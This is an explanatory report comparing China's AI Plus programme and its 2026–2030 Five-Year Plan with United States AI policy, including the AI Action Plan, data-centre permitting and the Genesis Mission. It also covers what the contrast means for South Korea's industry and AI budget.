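# China's AI Plus strategy compared with United States and South Korean AI policy

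## Three AI policies and the contrast drawn between them

In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the country's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 and makes the wide use of artificial intelligence across the economy one of its main aims. China is pursuing this aim through AI Plus, a national programme that the government outlined in 2024 and detailed in August 2025. Over the following months, analysts in several countries drew a similar contrast, saying that China had entered a phase of practical deployment while the United States still based its position on technology, above all on having the most capable models. South Korea, which trades with both and wants to be the world's third AI power, has to decide how much of each approach to copy.

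Some sources draw the contrast more strongly than others. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* says the plan gives priority to broad deployment "rather than focusing exclusively on frontier innovation", which leaves room for considerable frontier work. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) goes further and attributes different theories of how a country wins to the two governments. It describes an American theory that a lead in raw capability turns into lasting strategic advantage, and a Chinese theory that adoption, scale and building AI into physical systems will matter more in the end. By September, VandeHei (2026) had reduced the contrast to a slogan in *Inside China's mind on AI*, writing that China was obsessed with state control and adoption, and America with "developing superior AI faster".

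Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, described the change in similar terms, saying that AI had moved past isolated pilot projects, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). Nam Eun-young, a trade professor at Dongguk University, similarly told Korean technology executives that Beijing had shifted its policy emphasis from supplying technology to securing data and creating demand, according to 조's *중국, AI 실증 넘어 '속도 조절' 단계까지 진입* (2026).

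The phrase "deployment phase" describes the Chinese government's intentions better than it describes Chinese business. Xinhua's *비용은 내리고 활용은 넓히고...'실험실' 박차고 나온 中 AI 상용화 현주소* (2026) reports that a Chinese state research institute surveyed more than 6,000 small and medium-sized firms and found that about half used AI in some way. But 45% were still trying it out in part of their work, and only about 4% had introduced it across the business.

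Some readers of the plan doubt the contrast, or at least how sharp it is. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics found "striking similarities" between the Chinese plan and the American AI Action Plan, since both aim to speed up AI's development and spread. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" given how well Chinese developers were doing.

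### The Two Sessions and the standing of a Five-Year Plan

The Two Sessions are the annual meetings of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body. Two documents from the 2026 meetings matter here, the Government Work Report and the Five-Year Plan. Premier Li Qiang presented the Government Work Report on 5 March. *AI to Drive China's Quality Economic Growth Over the Next 5 Years* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) explains that the report sets the direction of economic policy for the current year, including a growth target of 4.5 to 5%. The Five-Year Plan covers a longer period and took longer to prepare. The leadership released recommendations for it in October 2025, and delegates reviewed a draft in March. The congress adopted the outline at its closing meeting on 12 March, according to Nishanth P's *China's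 new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (2026).

How binding a five-year plan is varies by party and by passage. Some targets are firm, such as the draft's mandated 17% cut in carbon emissions per unit of GDP, reported in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)*. The AI passages are softer. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute told DigiChina that they mostly use verbs such as "support", "promote" and "explore", and he considers five-year plans in general to have long since become "high-level guidance". Ben Murphy, who translates Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, found this plan aspirational and lacking in specifics. For example, it encourages state laboratories to share scientific data with companies but does not specify which companies get it or how much.

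For ministries and provinces, the plan is largely an instruction to write further plans, which tend to contain the detail it lacks. In October 2026 the central cyberspace commission published its own five-year plan for digital infrastructure and technology. Xinhua's *中 '제15차 5개년 정보화 계획' 발표...육·해·공·우주 아우르는 차세대 통신망 구축* (2026) lists some of its ten main tasks. The municipality of Chongqing has issued a five-year plan for AI alone that emphasizes robots and AI agents for particular industries. Ministries also carry out AI Plus through joint policy papers. One of these, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, has two appendices on how to deploy large models in industries such as aerospace, pharmaceuticals and semiconductors.

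Vague wording can still put strong pressure on local officials. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes in the DigiChina forum how local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional and national performance targets, often with little regard for demand or the capacity of the local grid. This is nearly the opposite of the usual worry about a vague plan, which is that provinces will ignore it. Under the new plan, the central government takes back authority over where data centres are built.

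The central government has tighter control over the large enterprises it owns. Their supervisor, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, says it has made their plans for 2026 to 2030 more binding and drawn up 106 industry action plans. Xinhua's *中 중앙기업, '15차 5개년 계획' 본격 시동...AI·인프라 투자 확대* (2026) reports that these companies plan to invest about 2 trillion yuan in six infrastructure networks in 2026. This total is not a measure of AI spending, because the networks include water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics as well as computing.

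The plan influences private companies mainly through financial incentives. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management, also in the DigiChina forum, argues that the state makes it cheaper for firms to align with the plan rather than directing them to build specific models or adopt particular chips. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when public buyers compare bids, and energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI processors. The model developer Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final, because public contracts already required it in practice.

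China's plans do not reliably predict how sectors will grow. SHIO's *15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that some sectors favoured by planners fade when demand weakens or costs rise. Others grow much faster than planned. Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, notes that China added 55 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2021 and 315 in 2025, growth that he says dramatically eclipsed the previous plan.

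### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Mythos was one in the spring of 2026. JPMorganChase says it found software vulnerabilities that the most advanced human experts had missed.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. A single system could draft a contract as well as a lawyer and design a chemistry experiment as well as a chemist. Definitions of AGI vary, and forecasts of its arrival vary with them. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a near-term thing", while many others doubt it will ever arrive.

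Compute is the processing capacity of the chips used to train and run AI models. A country's compute depends on how many of these chips it has, how good they are and how well it uses them. China's central state-owned companies, for instance, operate six clusters of roughly 10,000 Chinese-made processor cards each.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. Users can reach a closed model only through a service that its owner controls. The best-known open family is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026 (Luong, 2026). Many writers call open-weight models "open-source", although strictly that term also requires the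 developer to release the training code and data.

Kong and Li (2026) observe in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* that Chinese policy now treats AI as a general-purpose technology. Many industries can use such a technology, and it changes how they work. Electricity is the standard example.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users through the rest of an economy. In one small example, the Chinese company Robotera began a trial of its parcel-sorting robot in Guangzhou in March 2026, and by December the robot was in use at 11 sites in eight cities in the same province. Full diffusion would mean that most logistics firms had such machines, including those without their own engineers.

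### Three tests

Much of the commentary compares Chinese government policy with the decisions of American investors and companies. JPMorganChase counts the deployment of abundant private capital as part of the American "strategy", although investors control that capital and the government does not. The Star's *‘Two sessions’, two paths* (2026), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, compares a Chinese state plan with American companies' decision to keep their models closed and charge for them. Even if both observations are accurate, they do not show that the two governments have opposite policies.

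A policy is application-first if its main targets, money and instruments go to the use of AI in the economy, and frontier-first if they go to building the most capable models and keeping a lead in them. Three separate tests show how well a country fits either label: what its official documents target, where the money goes, and what its firms do.

The document test requires actual goals and instructions, for which word counts are a popular but poor substitute. Chorzempa found 52 mentions of AI in the new plan and six in the previous one. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis, gives a total of 30 for the new plan and discusses each one. Even an agreed count would show only that AI had become prominent. A goal for the share of firms using AI suggests a focus on application, while a goal for leadership in model performance suggests a focus on the frontier. Goals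 for compute could indicate either, because the same data centre can train a new model or run an existing one for customers.

On money, the figures most often cited are for private investment. 吳 (2026), in *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型*, takes them from Stanford University's AI Index:

| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion |
| China | $12.4 billion |
| South Korea | about $1 billion |

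The gap is enormous, but the totals do not separate frontier models from applications, and they exclude public money. This exclusion matters for China, where much support comes through state banks, public purchasing and local subsidies. Triolo reports that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, though this figure covers all technology, not just AI. A fair comparison of the policies by spending therefore needs to separate public from private funds and identify what each pays for.

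The company test is based on which models firms train, how they release and price them, and whether businesses outside the technology sector adopt them. Luong reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors. Both practices suit a policy of wide use, but firms may have their own reasons for them. Sun interprets the Chinese developer DeepSeek's open releases as a commercial bet, because when compute is scarce it can make sense to give the model away and compete on efficiency.

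The document test and the company test can give different results, as they do for China. AI Plus aims to put AI into every sector, so it passes the document test for an application-first policy. China's leading laboratories pass the company test less easily. On 10 March 2026 Chinese developers had seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models on one widely used index, by Caixin's count, and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI. Official policy is also mixed. Xinhua's *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인* (2026) reports that Xin Guobin, a vice-minister of industry, has promised support for high-performance training chips and frontier research alongside the push into factories.

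### South Korea's stake

The contrast between American and Chinese policy matters to South Korea's main industries. The country depends on exporting manufactured goods and is a leading maker of the memory chips that AI data centres need in large quantities. American spending on frontier models increases demand for those chips, while Chinese success in putting AI into factories would strengthen Korean manufacturers' competitors. At a round table reported in *Korea must navigate US-China AI rivalry with strategic clarity* (Nam, 2026), Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, said that American efforts to shut China out of supply chains create openings for Korean memory chips, power infrastructure and energy storage. Lim also warned that China could retaliate, as it did after the dispute over an American missile-defence system in South Korea. Another participant, a former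 national security adviser, thought that Seoul should consult Washington even on permissible cooperation with China, to avoid breaching US export controls.

South Korea trails both the United States and China in AI models, which gives it reason to look at both approaches. *엄열 과기정통부 실장 AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임* (안, 2026) reports figures that a senior science ministry official presented in November 2026. South Korea's best model scored 47 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 63 for the best American model and 60 for the best Chinese one. About 91% of Koreans who used AI apps that October used ChatGPT. *AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* (김, 2026) reports that in December parliament approved a 2027 science ministry budget with 9.4 trillion won for AI, to be spent on home-grown models, compute and the use of AI in industry.

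## What China's AI Plus programme consists of

AI Plus is a set of policy documents. The central government sets goals and dates, ministries write plans for particular sectors, and provinces, cities and state-owned companies provide subsidies and places to test the technology.

### From Internet Plus to AI Plus

AI Plus is named after Internet Plus, a 2015 government plan to bring the internet into traditional industries. That plan was the first national policy document to mention AI, according to *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay in the US journal American Affairs, and it emphasised cars, factories and homes. A 2017 national AI plan aimed for a first-mover advantage, and the 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, listed AI among several frontier industries. Kong and Li write that during those years the state built digital infrastructure such as computing hubs,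 data centres and 5G networks, and used AI mainly to upgrade manufacturing and services. The Chinese news site Huanqiu presents Internet Plus and AI Plus as stages of a longer programme called Digital China.

The term "AI Plus" first appeared in the 2024 Government Work Report, and in the 2025 report the government promised to continue the initiative, according to Xinhua's *China's AI push shaping a burgeoning 'smart economy'* (2026). The State Council, China's central government, set out the details in August 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). It issued the document as "opinions", a type of instruction to lower levels of the state, and addressed it to every province and central ministry. The document came out shortly after the White House published its AI Action Plan, but American Affairs points out that it mentions neither the United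 States nor competition.

### Six fields and three dates

The Opinions cover six fields. In science, the State Council wants AI to speed up discovery and help turn laboratory results into products. In industry, it wants AI used at every stage from design to operation. This field also includes crop breeding, farm machinery and services such as law and logistics. Consumption covers products such as connected cars, AI phones and wearable devices. "People's livelihoods" covers work, education, health and elder care, while governance covers city management, disaster warning, policing and the award of public contracts. In the last field, global cooperation, China promises to help developing countries build up their AI and backs the United Nations as the main forum for AI rules.

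The State Council wants AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to be used in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. It also wants officials to use AI to assess risks to employment and to steer innovation towards areas that create many jobs.

The goals for the whole programme are short:

| Year | Goals, in the State Council's terms |
|---|---|
| 2027 | "broad and deep integration of AI with six key fields"; a "penetration rate" above 70% for "new generation smart terminal devices" and "intelligent agents" |
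| 2030 | an "adoption rate" above 90% for the same devices and agents; the intelligent economy as "a major growth pole" |
| 2035 | China has "fully entered the new intelligent economy and smart society development stage" |

Both percentages refer to devices and agents, not to shares of firms or industries. American Affairs, for example, reports the first as 70% integration of AI in the six fields, a target the State Council did not set.

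Eight further sections of the Opinions cover what the six fields need: models, data, compute, tools for building applications, open-source software, skilled people, finance and law, and security. These sections contain no numerical goals. They include basic research on how models are built, breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, so the programme covers the supply of AI as well as its use. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) coordinates the programme, and the council tells each region to adapt the work to local conditions.

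### What the work report and the Plan added in 2026

The 2026 work report was the first to call for "new forms of smart economy". Chen Changsheng, who helped draft it, said the aim was to widen and deepen the use of AI in all industries, according to China Daily (2026). Zhou Li'an, an economist at Peking University, interpreted the phrase more broadly, telling Xinhua that AI was becoming a basic element of the economic system that influences how resources are allocated and industries are organised. The State Council had already used the term in August 2025, so the work report mainly raised its status.

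In the Chinese government's *Report on the Work of the Government*, Premier Li promised faster use of smart devices and AI agents, large-scale commercial use of AI in key sectors, and support for open-source communities. He also promised new projects for "hyper-scale intelligent computing clusters" and better coordination between computing capacity and electricity supply. The Five-Year Plan commits only to feasibility studies for the clusters, according to EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation made for a project on Chinese legal reform.

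The Plan keeps the six fields of the Opinions and adds more specific tasks to each, such as regulating power grids, forecasting the output of new energy sources and helping doctors in local clinics with diagnosis. It encourages public bodies to buy computing services and lease capacity, promises lower computing costs for small firms, and includes a clause on exploring paths to "general AI". It also allows government offices to use large language models, though in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner".

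One relevant headline target in the Plan is for the core industries of the digital economy to produce 12.5% of GDP by 2030, up from 10.5% in 2024. With GDP now just above 140 trillion yuan, two percentage points come to about 2.8 trillion yuan a year. The Plan labels the target "anticipatory", which is weaker than the "binding" label on its targets for carbon emissions and grain capacity. The target is also an odd measure for a programme about applying AI, because it covers the industries that supply digital products and services. A steel mill that cuts its costs with AI does not directly raise those industries' share of GDP. None of the Plan's 20 headline indicators measures how widely the economy uses AI, and its chapter on AI Plus does not repeat the 70% and 90% goals.

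### The manufacturing plan

Manufacturing is the best place to see how the slogan becomes a set of instructions. Eight central bodies jointly issued the "AI + Manufacturing" Opinions: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the cyberspace administration, the NDRC, the ministries of education and commerce, the supervisor of central state-owned companies, the market regulator and the National Data Administration. They dated the document 25 December 2025, and the industry ministry posted it on 7 January 2026. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and its partners set these targets for 2027:

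| What manufacturing should have by 2027 | Number |
|---|---|
| General-purpose large models in deep use | 3 to 5 |
| High-level industrial agents | 1,000 |
| High-quality industrial datasets | 100 |
| Typical application scenarios in wide use | 500 |
| Benchmark companies for others to copy | 1,000 |
| Globally influential companies with a dominant "ecosystem" | 2 to 3 |

A "scenario" in Chinese policy is a specific task in a specific setting, such as finding flaws on a production line. The ministries also want specialised models for every branch of manufacturing, and expect developers to build them alongside the few general ones.

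The document then sets out who should do what. Leading companies and central state-owned enterprises should experiment first and open their operations to large-scale trials. Factories should appoint chief data officers and organize their records, because a model built for an industry needs data from that industry. Teams of experts should visit industrial parks and match firms that have a problem with firms that sell a solution. Local governments should hand out vouchers for computing and models, telecommunications operators should offer AI services to industry, and trade bodies should publish directories of good suppliers. Universities have to plan courses around the expected demand for staff.

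An appendix covers each branch in turn. For cement, the ministries want models that adjust the mix of raw materials, control kiln firing and predict the strength of clinker, the material that mills grind into cement. For steel, they want agents that monitor critical equipment, trace defects to their cause and adjust production schedules as conditions change. Some firms began earlier. Qian Gang, the chairman of CITIC Pacific Special Steel, told Xinhua that his company had developed more than 100 specialised models.

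Much of this is specific enough for a plant manager to act on, unlike the Five-Year Plan, but most of the verbs are "encourage", "support" and "guide". The targets are national totals, and the main text doesn't divide the 1,000 agents among provinces or define "high-level". For funding, the ministries refer to existing channels and the national AI fund. American Affairs regards the figures as indications of direction, with the details left to local officials. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, similarly reads the 70% and 90% goals as signals of where Beijing expects officials and firms to focus.

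### The instruments

Sector plans like the one for manufacturing are the first instrument. The National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025) does the same job for energy, and in April 2026 the education ministry published a plan for schools and universities, available in English as CSET's *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026). (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.)

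Provinces write their own versions, sometimes ahead of the centre. Guangdong's AI and robotics leading group office, in *“人工智能+”应用场景（第一批）* (2025), listed 30 categories of use in manufacturing, education, health care and safety in April, four months before the State Council issued its Opinions. The entry for electronics, for example, proposes a model that links the materials and processing settings of small components to their performance, so that a factory can adjust its process and reject fewer parts. The office told the regulators of each industry to open up such uses and to choose successful cases for publication.

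State-owned firms and public bodies serve as early customers. An AI developer without clients struggles to get industrial data or a trial site, and a large public company can offer both. Shanghai SASAC, the agency that supervises the city's state-owned companies, collects and advertises their needs. Its *2024 年上海国资国企数字化转型应用场景清单* (2024) names each company and gives what it wants delivered and an email address. The airport operator, for instance, wanted data on how long passengers queue and 46 sets of a new system for guiding aircraft to their stands. Many entries are ordinary digital projects, such as contract management, with no obvious need for AI.

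Shenzhen's list fits the aims of AI Plus more closely. In its fifth batch, the city's industry and information technology bureau published 50 scenarios for government work alone. One is a service that would answer legal questions at any hour and draft recommendations on arbitration for the roughly 500,000 people involved in labour disputes in the city. Another would check medical bills for treatments unrelated to the patient's claimed work injury. The entries also explain how other cities could reuse the tool. Such lists are evidence of demand, although an advertised need may not lead to a purchase.

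The 2026 work report extends the same method to the largest companies by calling on central state-owned enterprises to take the lead in opening scenarios for AI use. The Plan also encourages public purchasing of computing services, which similarly gives data centres a customer.

Standards matter because a tool adapted to one factory's machines may not work with another's. The manufacturing plan asks five standards bodies, including groups for data, AI chips and security, to develop common rules for hardware and software compatibility, applications and safety. It also calls for open protocols that let agents from different suppliers exchange information. American Affairs says small developers could face months of paperwork, but predicts that hardware standards will push manufacturers towards compatible designs.

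Vouchers are the best-known local subsidy. A company rents time at a data centre to train a model, and the city pays part of the bill, typically 30 to 60%. The NDRC encouraged the practice nationally in December 2023, and American Affairs lists Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Chengdu among the places that now offer vouchers. They are usually worth between $140,000 and $200,000, though Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million. Shanghai has paid up to 80% of training fees. Some cities also use the discount to steer firms towards Chinese-made compute. Beijing refunds 40% of its cost, compared with 30% for foreign compute.

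Part of this local money helps developers build models, because vouchers pay for training. Hangzhou's cash rewards favor applications. A developer there can receive 1 million yuan for releasing a model openly and 5 million yuan for a product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry.

The investment funds are larger. The National AI Industry Investment Fund started with 60 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion, under the finance and industry ministries. Hangzhou is preparing a $13 billion state fund, larger than the national one. The Bank of China announced in January 2025 that it would provide 1 trillion yuan in financing for the sector. Semiconductors may receive more public support than AI. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that the government planned up to 500 billion yuan in additional subsidies for chip companies.

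Adding these sums together would not give a budget for AI Plus, because funds buy shares in the hope of a return, bank loans must be repaid, and only the subsidies are given with no repayment or return expected. The Bank of China's money and Hangzhou's fund also cover the whole chain from chips to applications, so they do not show how much China spends on applying AI.

The computing network is the most centralised part of the system. Since 2022 the NDRC has run "East Data, West Computing", a scheme of eight hubs and ten data-centre clusters that sends computing work from coastal cities to inland provinces with cheap land and power. Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province with no important AI laboratory, has more than 50 data centres. American Affairs estimates that their combined AI capacity is comparable to about 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of what the US company xAI controls at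 a single site in Memphis. The network is therefore partly a way to cope with a shortage of good chips, because it moves work to machines that would otherwise be idle.

### A pilot base, from problem to product

In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, says that strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost hold back large-scale use of AI in manufacturing more than the models themselves do. Beijing has designed national pilot bases to address these obstacles. "Pilot" translates a Chinese term for the stage between a laboratory prototype and full production, when engineers find out whether something works at a realistic scale.

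China has more than 30 such bases, according to Xinhua. In the high-tech zone of Jinan, in the eastern province of Shandong, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building one for industrial software, which factories use to design products, control production and manage the business. Developers of this software share several problems, as their products are hard to upgrade, awkward to use and reflect a poor understanding of what happens on a factory floor.

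A small developer that wanted to add AI to a scheduling program would normally have to find computing power, industrial data and a manufacturer willing to risk a production line. A pilot base should bring these together. CCTV's *“十五五”时期我国将深化拓展“人工智能+”行动* (2026) reports that the NDRC's instructions are to coordinate the supply of compute, models and data around problems common to a whole industry. The Jinan base will next run trials in 20 demonstration scenarios, which Shang Guangyong, its technical lead, wants to use to develop a testing method that others can copy. The last stage for the bases in general is to turn what worked into standards, so that other factories do not have to start from scratch.

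Inspur Yunzhou was still building the base at the start of December 2026, and the 20 trials are still only planned. Industrial software will be a demanding test of the idea because the variety of factories Yang describes makes a solution hard to reuse.

### The priorities of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the NDRC held a press conference on the next stage of the programme. Wang Ruomeng, the official who had described the move beyond isolated pilots, said that China now had more than 10,000 advanced smart factories, which widely use AI to inspect quality, monitor production and diagnose faults. Ten days later CCTV reported the NDRC's priorities for the period to 2030. The NDRC will organise projects to solve difficult problems in applying AI, beginning with dangerous, dirty, tiring, tedious or difficult work, such as mining, work at height and emergency relief. It will also continue the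 pilot bases in manufacturing, energy, transport and health care, and it promises better rules and attention to AI's effects on society.

This list is much narrower than the six fields of 2025 and easier to defend. A machine that replaces a miner at the rock face prevents injuries even if it saves little money, and few people want the job. The choice also fits the State Council's earlier wish to use AI agents where labour is short or the risk is high. Zhu Keli, head of the China Institute of New Economy, told Xinhua that mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics could adopt AI first because their problems are clear and the value of solving them is measurable. He wants education, health care and public administration to adopt it more slowly.

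The commission described its method as using practical applications to drive technical innovation, but officials at the same press conference also promised more basic research and breakthroughs in core technologies.

### How the programme can fail

Duplication is the best-documented danger. Local officials win promotion by producing visible achievements, within their term of office, in fields that Beijing favours, so they tend to choose the same fields. In July 2025, a month before the State Council issued its Opinions, President Xi Jinping complained that provinces were all pursuing AI, computing power and electric cars. American Affairs quotes him as asking, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?"

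Kendra Schaefer, who described the local building race in the DigiChina forum, cites a state-backed think tank that puts the use of cloud computing at about 28% in China and roughly 60% in the United States. Chinese state companies and government agencies have preferred to keep machines on their own premises. According to Schaefer, this has led to scattered small data centres that compete for the same scarce AI chips and use them less efficiently than a large cloud company would.

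Beijing's policy tools encourage some of this. A province that wants money from the national fund usually has to commit its own, and officials who have committed money need visible results. Cities also compete with one another by offering vouchers. American Affairs treats this rivalry mainly as a strength because successful policies spread quickly between cities, but the same copying also produces redundant data centres. Arcesati notes that many of the local governments now joining in are short of cash.

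The central government has responded with controls on investment. It has taken back control over where data centres are built. It also uses the Plan to tighten supervision of public investment from the feasibility study onwards, and promises lists of what local governments may and may not offer to attract companies. The work report repeats this promise and adds stricter rules on tax breaks and subsidies. These measures address the right problem, but they do not change how officials earn promotion. Guizhou, the clearest case of a province with a distinct role, found it through cheap power and a mild climate, without an order from Beijing.

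The evidence on price wars in AI is thinner. Kong and Li describe aggressive pricing and free credits among Chinese cloud and model companies. They consider this an advantage because it makes experimenting cheap for start-ups and cities, though they also warn of overcapacity. Arcesati observes that many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit. Neither source shows that low prices have driven out sound firms or reduced investment in better products, the harm officials fear after what happened in solar panels and electric cars.

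The government is still worried about *neijuan*, usually translated as "involution" or "rat race" competition, in which many similar rivals work ever harder for no gain. In the manufacturing plan, the ministries ask firms to develop complementary strengths to avoid it. In its work report, the government promises to fight it across the economy through production controls, standards, enforcement of pricing rules and quality checks. The Plan, in EUCLERA's translation, also includes an early-warning system for excess capacity. Apart from the request in the manufacturing plan, these measures apply to industry in general, and regulators designed them more for goods like steel and solar panels than for software. Strict enforcement could also raise the low prices that help AI spread.

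Adoption for show is harder to detect. Zhu says that until recently China's AI progress centred on prototypes, demonstrations and contests between large models, and that many applications never got past the sample project. He warns against following the crowd and putting concepts ahead of results. In the survey of small and medium-sized firms, only about 4% had introduced AI across the business. This also suggests that some adoption is for show, although a firm that is still experimenting may be serious about it.

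Some of the official targets make the problem worse. A ministry can meet a target of 1,000 industrial agents or 500 scenarios without improving anyone's work. The State Council has asked for a "fault tolerance" system so that failed trials are not automatically punished, which should reduce the temptation to hide them. In the manufacturing plan, the ministries also promise to assess companies' actual progress and to create metrics for monitoring applications. Whether those metrics help will depend on what they measure. Arcesati suggests output per worker in each industry, which would be more informative for Beijing than the number of robots installed.

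## What United States policy puts first

In the United States, private companies decide which models to train and how many data centres to build, and they pay for most of it. The federal government influences those decisions through permits, export rules, research grants and purchasing. Since June 2026 it has also influenced when companies release their strongest models. The United States has no counterpart to the chain of ministries, provinces and state-owned companies that carries out AI Plus in China.

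JPMorganChase cites permitting reform and the Stargate initiative, with its hundreds of billions of dollars for AI infrastructure, as evidence of US priorities. President Trump announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, but it is a private venture led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The pursuit of AGI is also a company goal, and none of the recommendations in the federal government's AI plan mentions AGI.

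### The AI Action Plan

The White House published that plan in July 2025 and called it a roadmap to win a race for "global dominance" in AI. Its first pillar begins by saying that America must have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and must also lead in applying them. *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House's online summary, gives the reason: "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth".

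The first pillar, on innovation, has 15 headings, six of which deal mainly with using AI, or preparing to use it, in business, work, manufacturing, science, government and defence. In the full text, archived by Georgetown University as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House argues that "limited and slow adoption", above all in large, established organisations, is now the bottleneck, rather than the supply of models. It blames distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of standards, and singles out health care as slow. Its remedies include test sites where companies can try AI tools under a regulator's supervision, and studies of how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. Agencies are also to give frontier language models to all federal staff whose work could benefit. But the plan has no equivalent of China's 70% and 90% goals, and sets no target for the share of firms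 using AI.

The second pillar covers data centres, electricity and chip factories, and the third covers exports, export controls and the security risks of frontier models. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told Congress in January 2026 that the plan as a whole aimed to remove barriers to innovation, secure energy dominance and export American technology. He did not list domestic adoption as a separate aim, though removing barriers should lead to it.

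The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audits what agencies had done by 27 August 2026:

| Area | What the plan recommended | What agencies had done |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption by business | Test sites, standards for each sector, productivity studies | Funded testbeds in farming, transport and other fields |
| Adoption by government | A shared purchasing system, staff access to frontier models | Opened purchasing tools and negotiated access to commercial systems |
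| Manufacturing | Funding for robotics and related technologies | Invited research proposals on AI in chip design and production |
| Workforce | AI skills, retraining for displaced workers | Published guidance, opened an apprenticeship portal, announced about $50 million in grants |
| Models | Compute for researchers, support for open models, security tests | Supported over 600 research teams and published tests of Chinese models, but created no market for compute |
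| Data centres | Faster permits, federal land, a stronger grid | Put two projects into a fast-track process and selected sites, with no completed centre on record |
| Exports | Packages of American chips, models and software | Received 78 applications and named no packages |

Of the plan's 103 recommendations, agencies had produced the required public output for seven, partly carried out 54 and were working on nine. The auditors could not verify the other 33 from public records. "Completed" usually means only that an agency issued a document or opened a programme. The government has the purchasing tools, for instance, but the Government Accountability Office found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from the AI they had bought.

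The audit lists more money for infrastructure than for adoption, with about $1.9 billion on offer for the electricity grid and $50 million for retraining. Neither figure is a full budget for its area, and both are tiny compared with what companies spend.

Deregulation costs the government almost nothing and helps both developers and users. In December 2025 the president ordered a review to identify state AI laws that the federal government might challenge, and linked the review to decisions on federal grants. A month later the Justice Department set up a task force solely to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state AI laws but leave states their powers over areas such as child protection and zoning.

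### Permits, land and power

According to the plan, American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. Federal agencies can address the permitting part of this problem most directly. An executive order directed them to review environmental rules, offer federal land and admit large data centres to FAST-41, which coordinates the permits a big project needs from different agencies. An expansion of a QTS data centre in Richmond was the first such project to enter FAST-41, and a campus in Ohio followed. The Wilson Center has found no evidence so far that permits arrive sooner.

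The Department of Energy identified 16 possible federal sites in April 2025, before the plan came out, and later chose four for a first round. At the Savannah River site in South Carolina, the federal nuclear security agency has picked a company to negotiate a lease for a data centre with its own power supply. The two sides must still agree on the lease, and the project needs permits and safety reviews.

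Work on the grid is at an earlier stage. The $1.9 billion is for upgrading transmission, partly by putting better wires on existing lines. Federal energy regulators have also ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other very large users. The Wilson Center considers these steps substantial but found no new transmission capacity. It attributes the slow delivery mainly to how hard it has become to build anything large in America.

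None of this support favours either frontier models or applications. The companies that build the data centres choose what to run in them, so faster permits help frontier models only to the extent that the companies use the centres to develop or run those models.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a federal programme to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363 and put the Department of Energy in charge because it runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers. The department is to combine those computers, the government's scientific datasets and AI models into one platform. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of the work. Robotic laboratories would carry out some of the experiments.

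The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 problems of national importance, in fields such as advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy and semiconductors. It allowed 270 days, until 21 August 2026, for a first demonstration on at least one of them. The order provides no money, so the work depends on what Congress appropriates. Separately, the National Science Foundation has announced a $400 million network of laboratories that scientists can program and use remotely.

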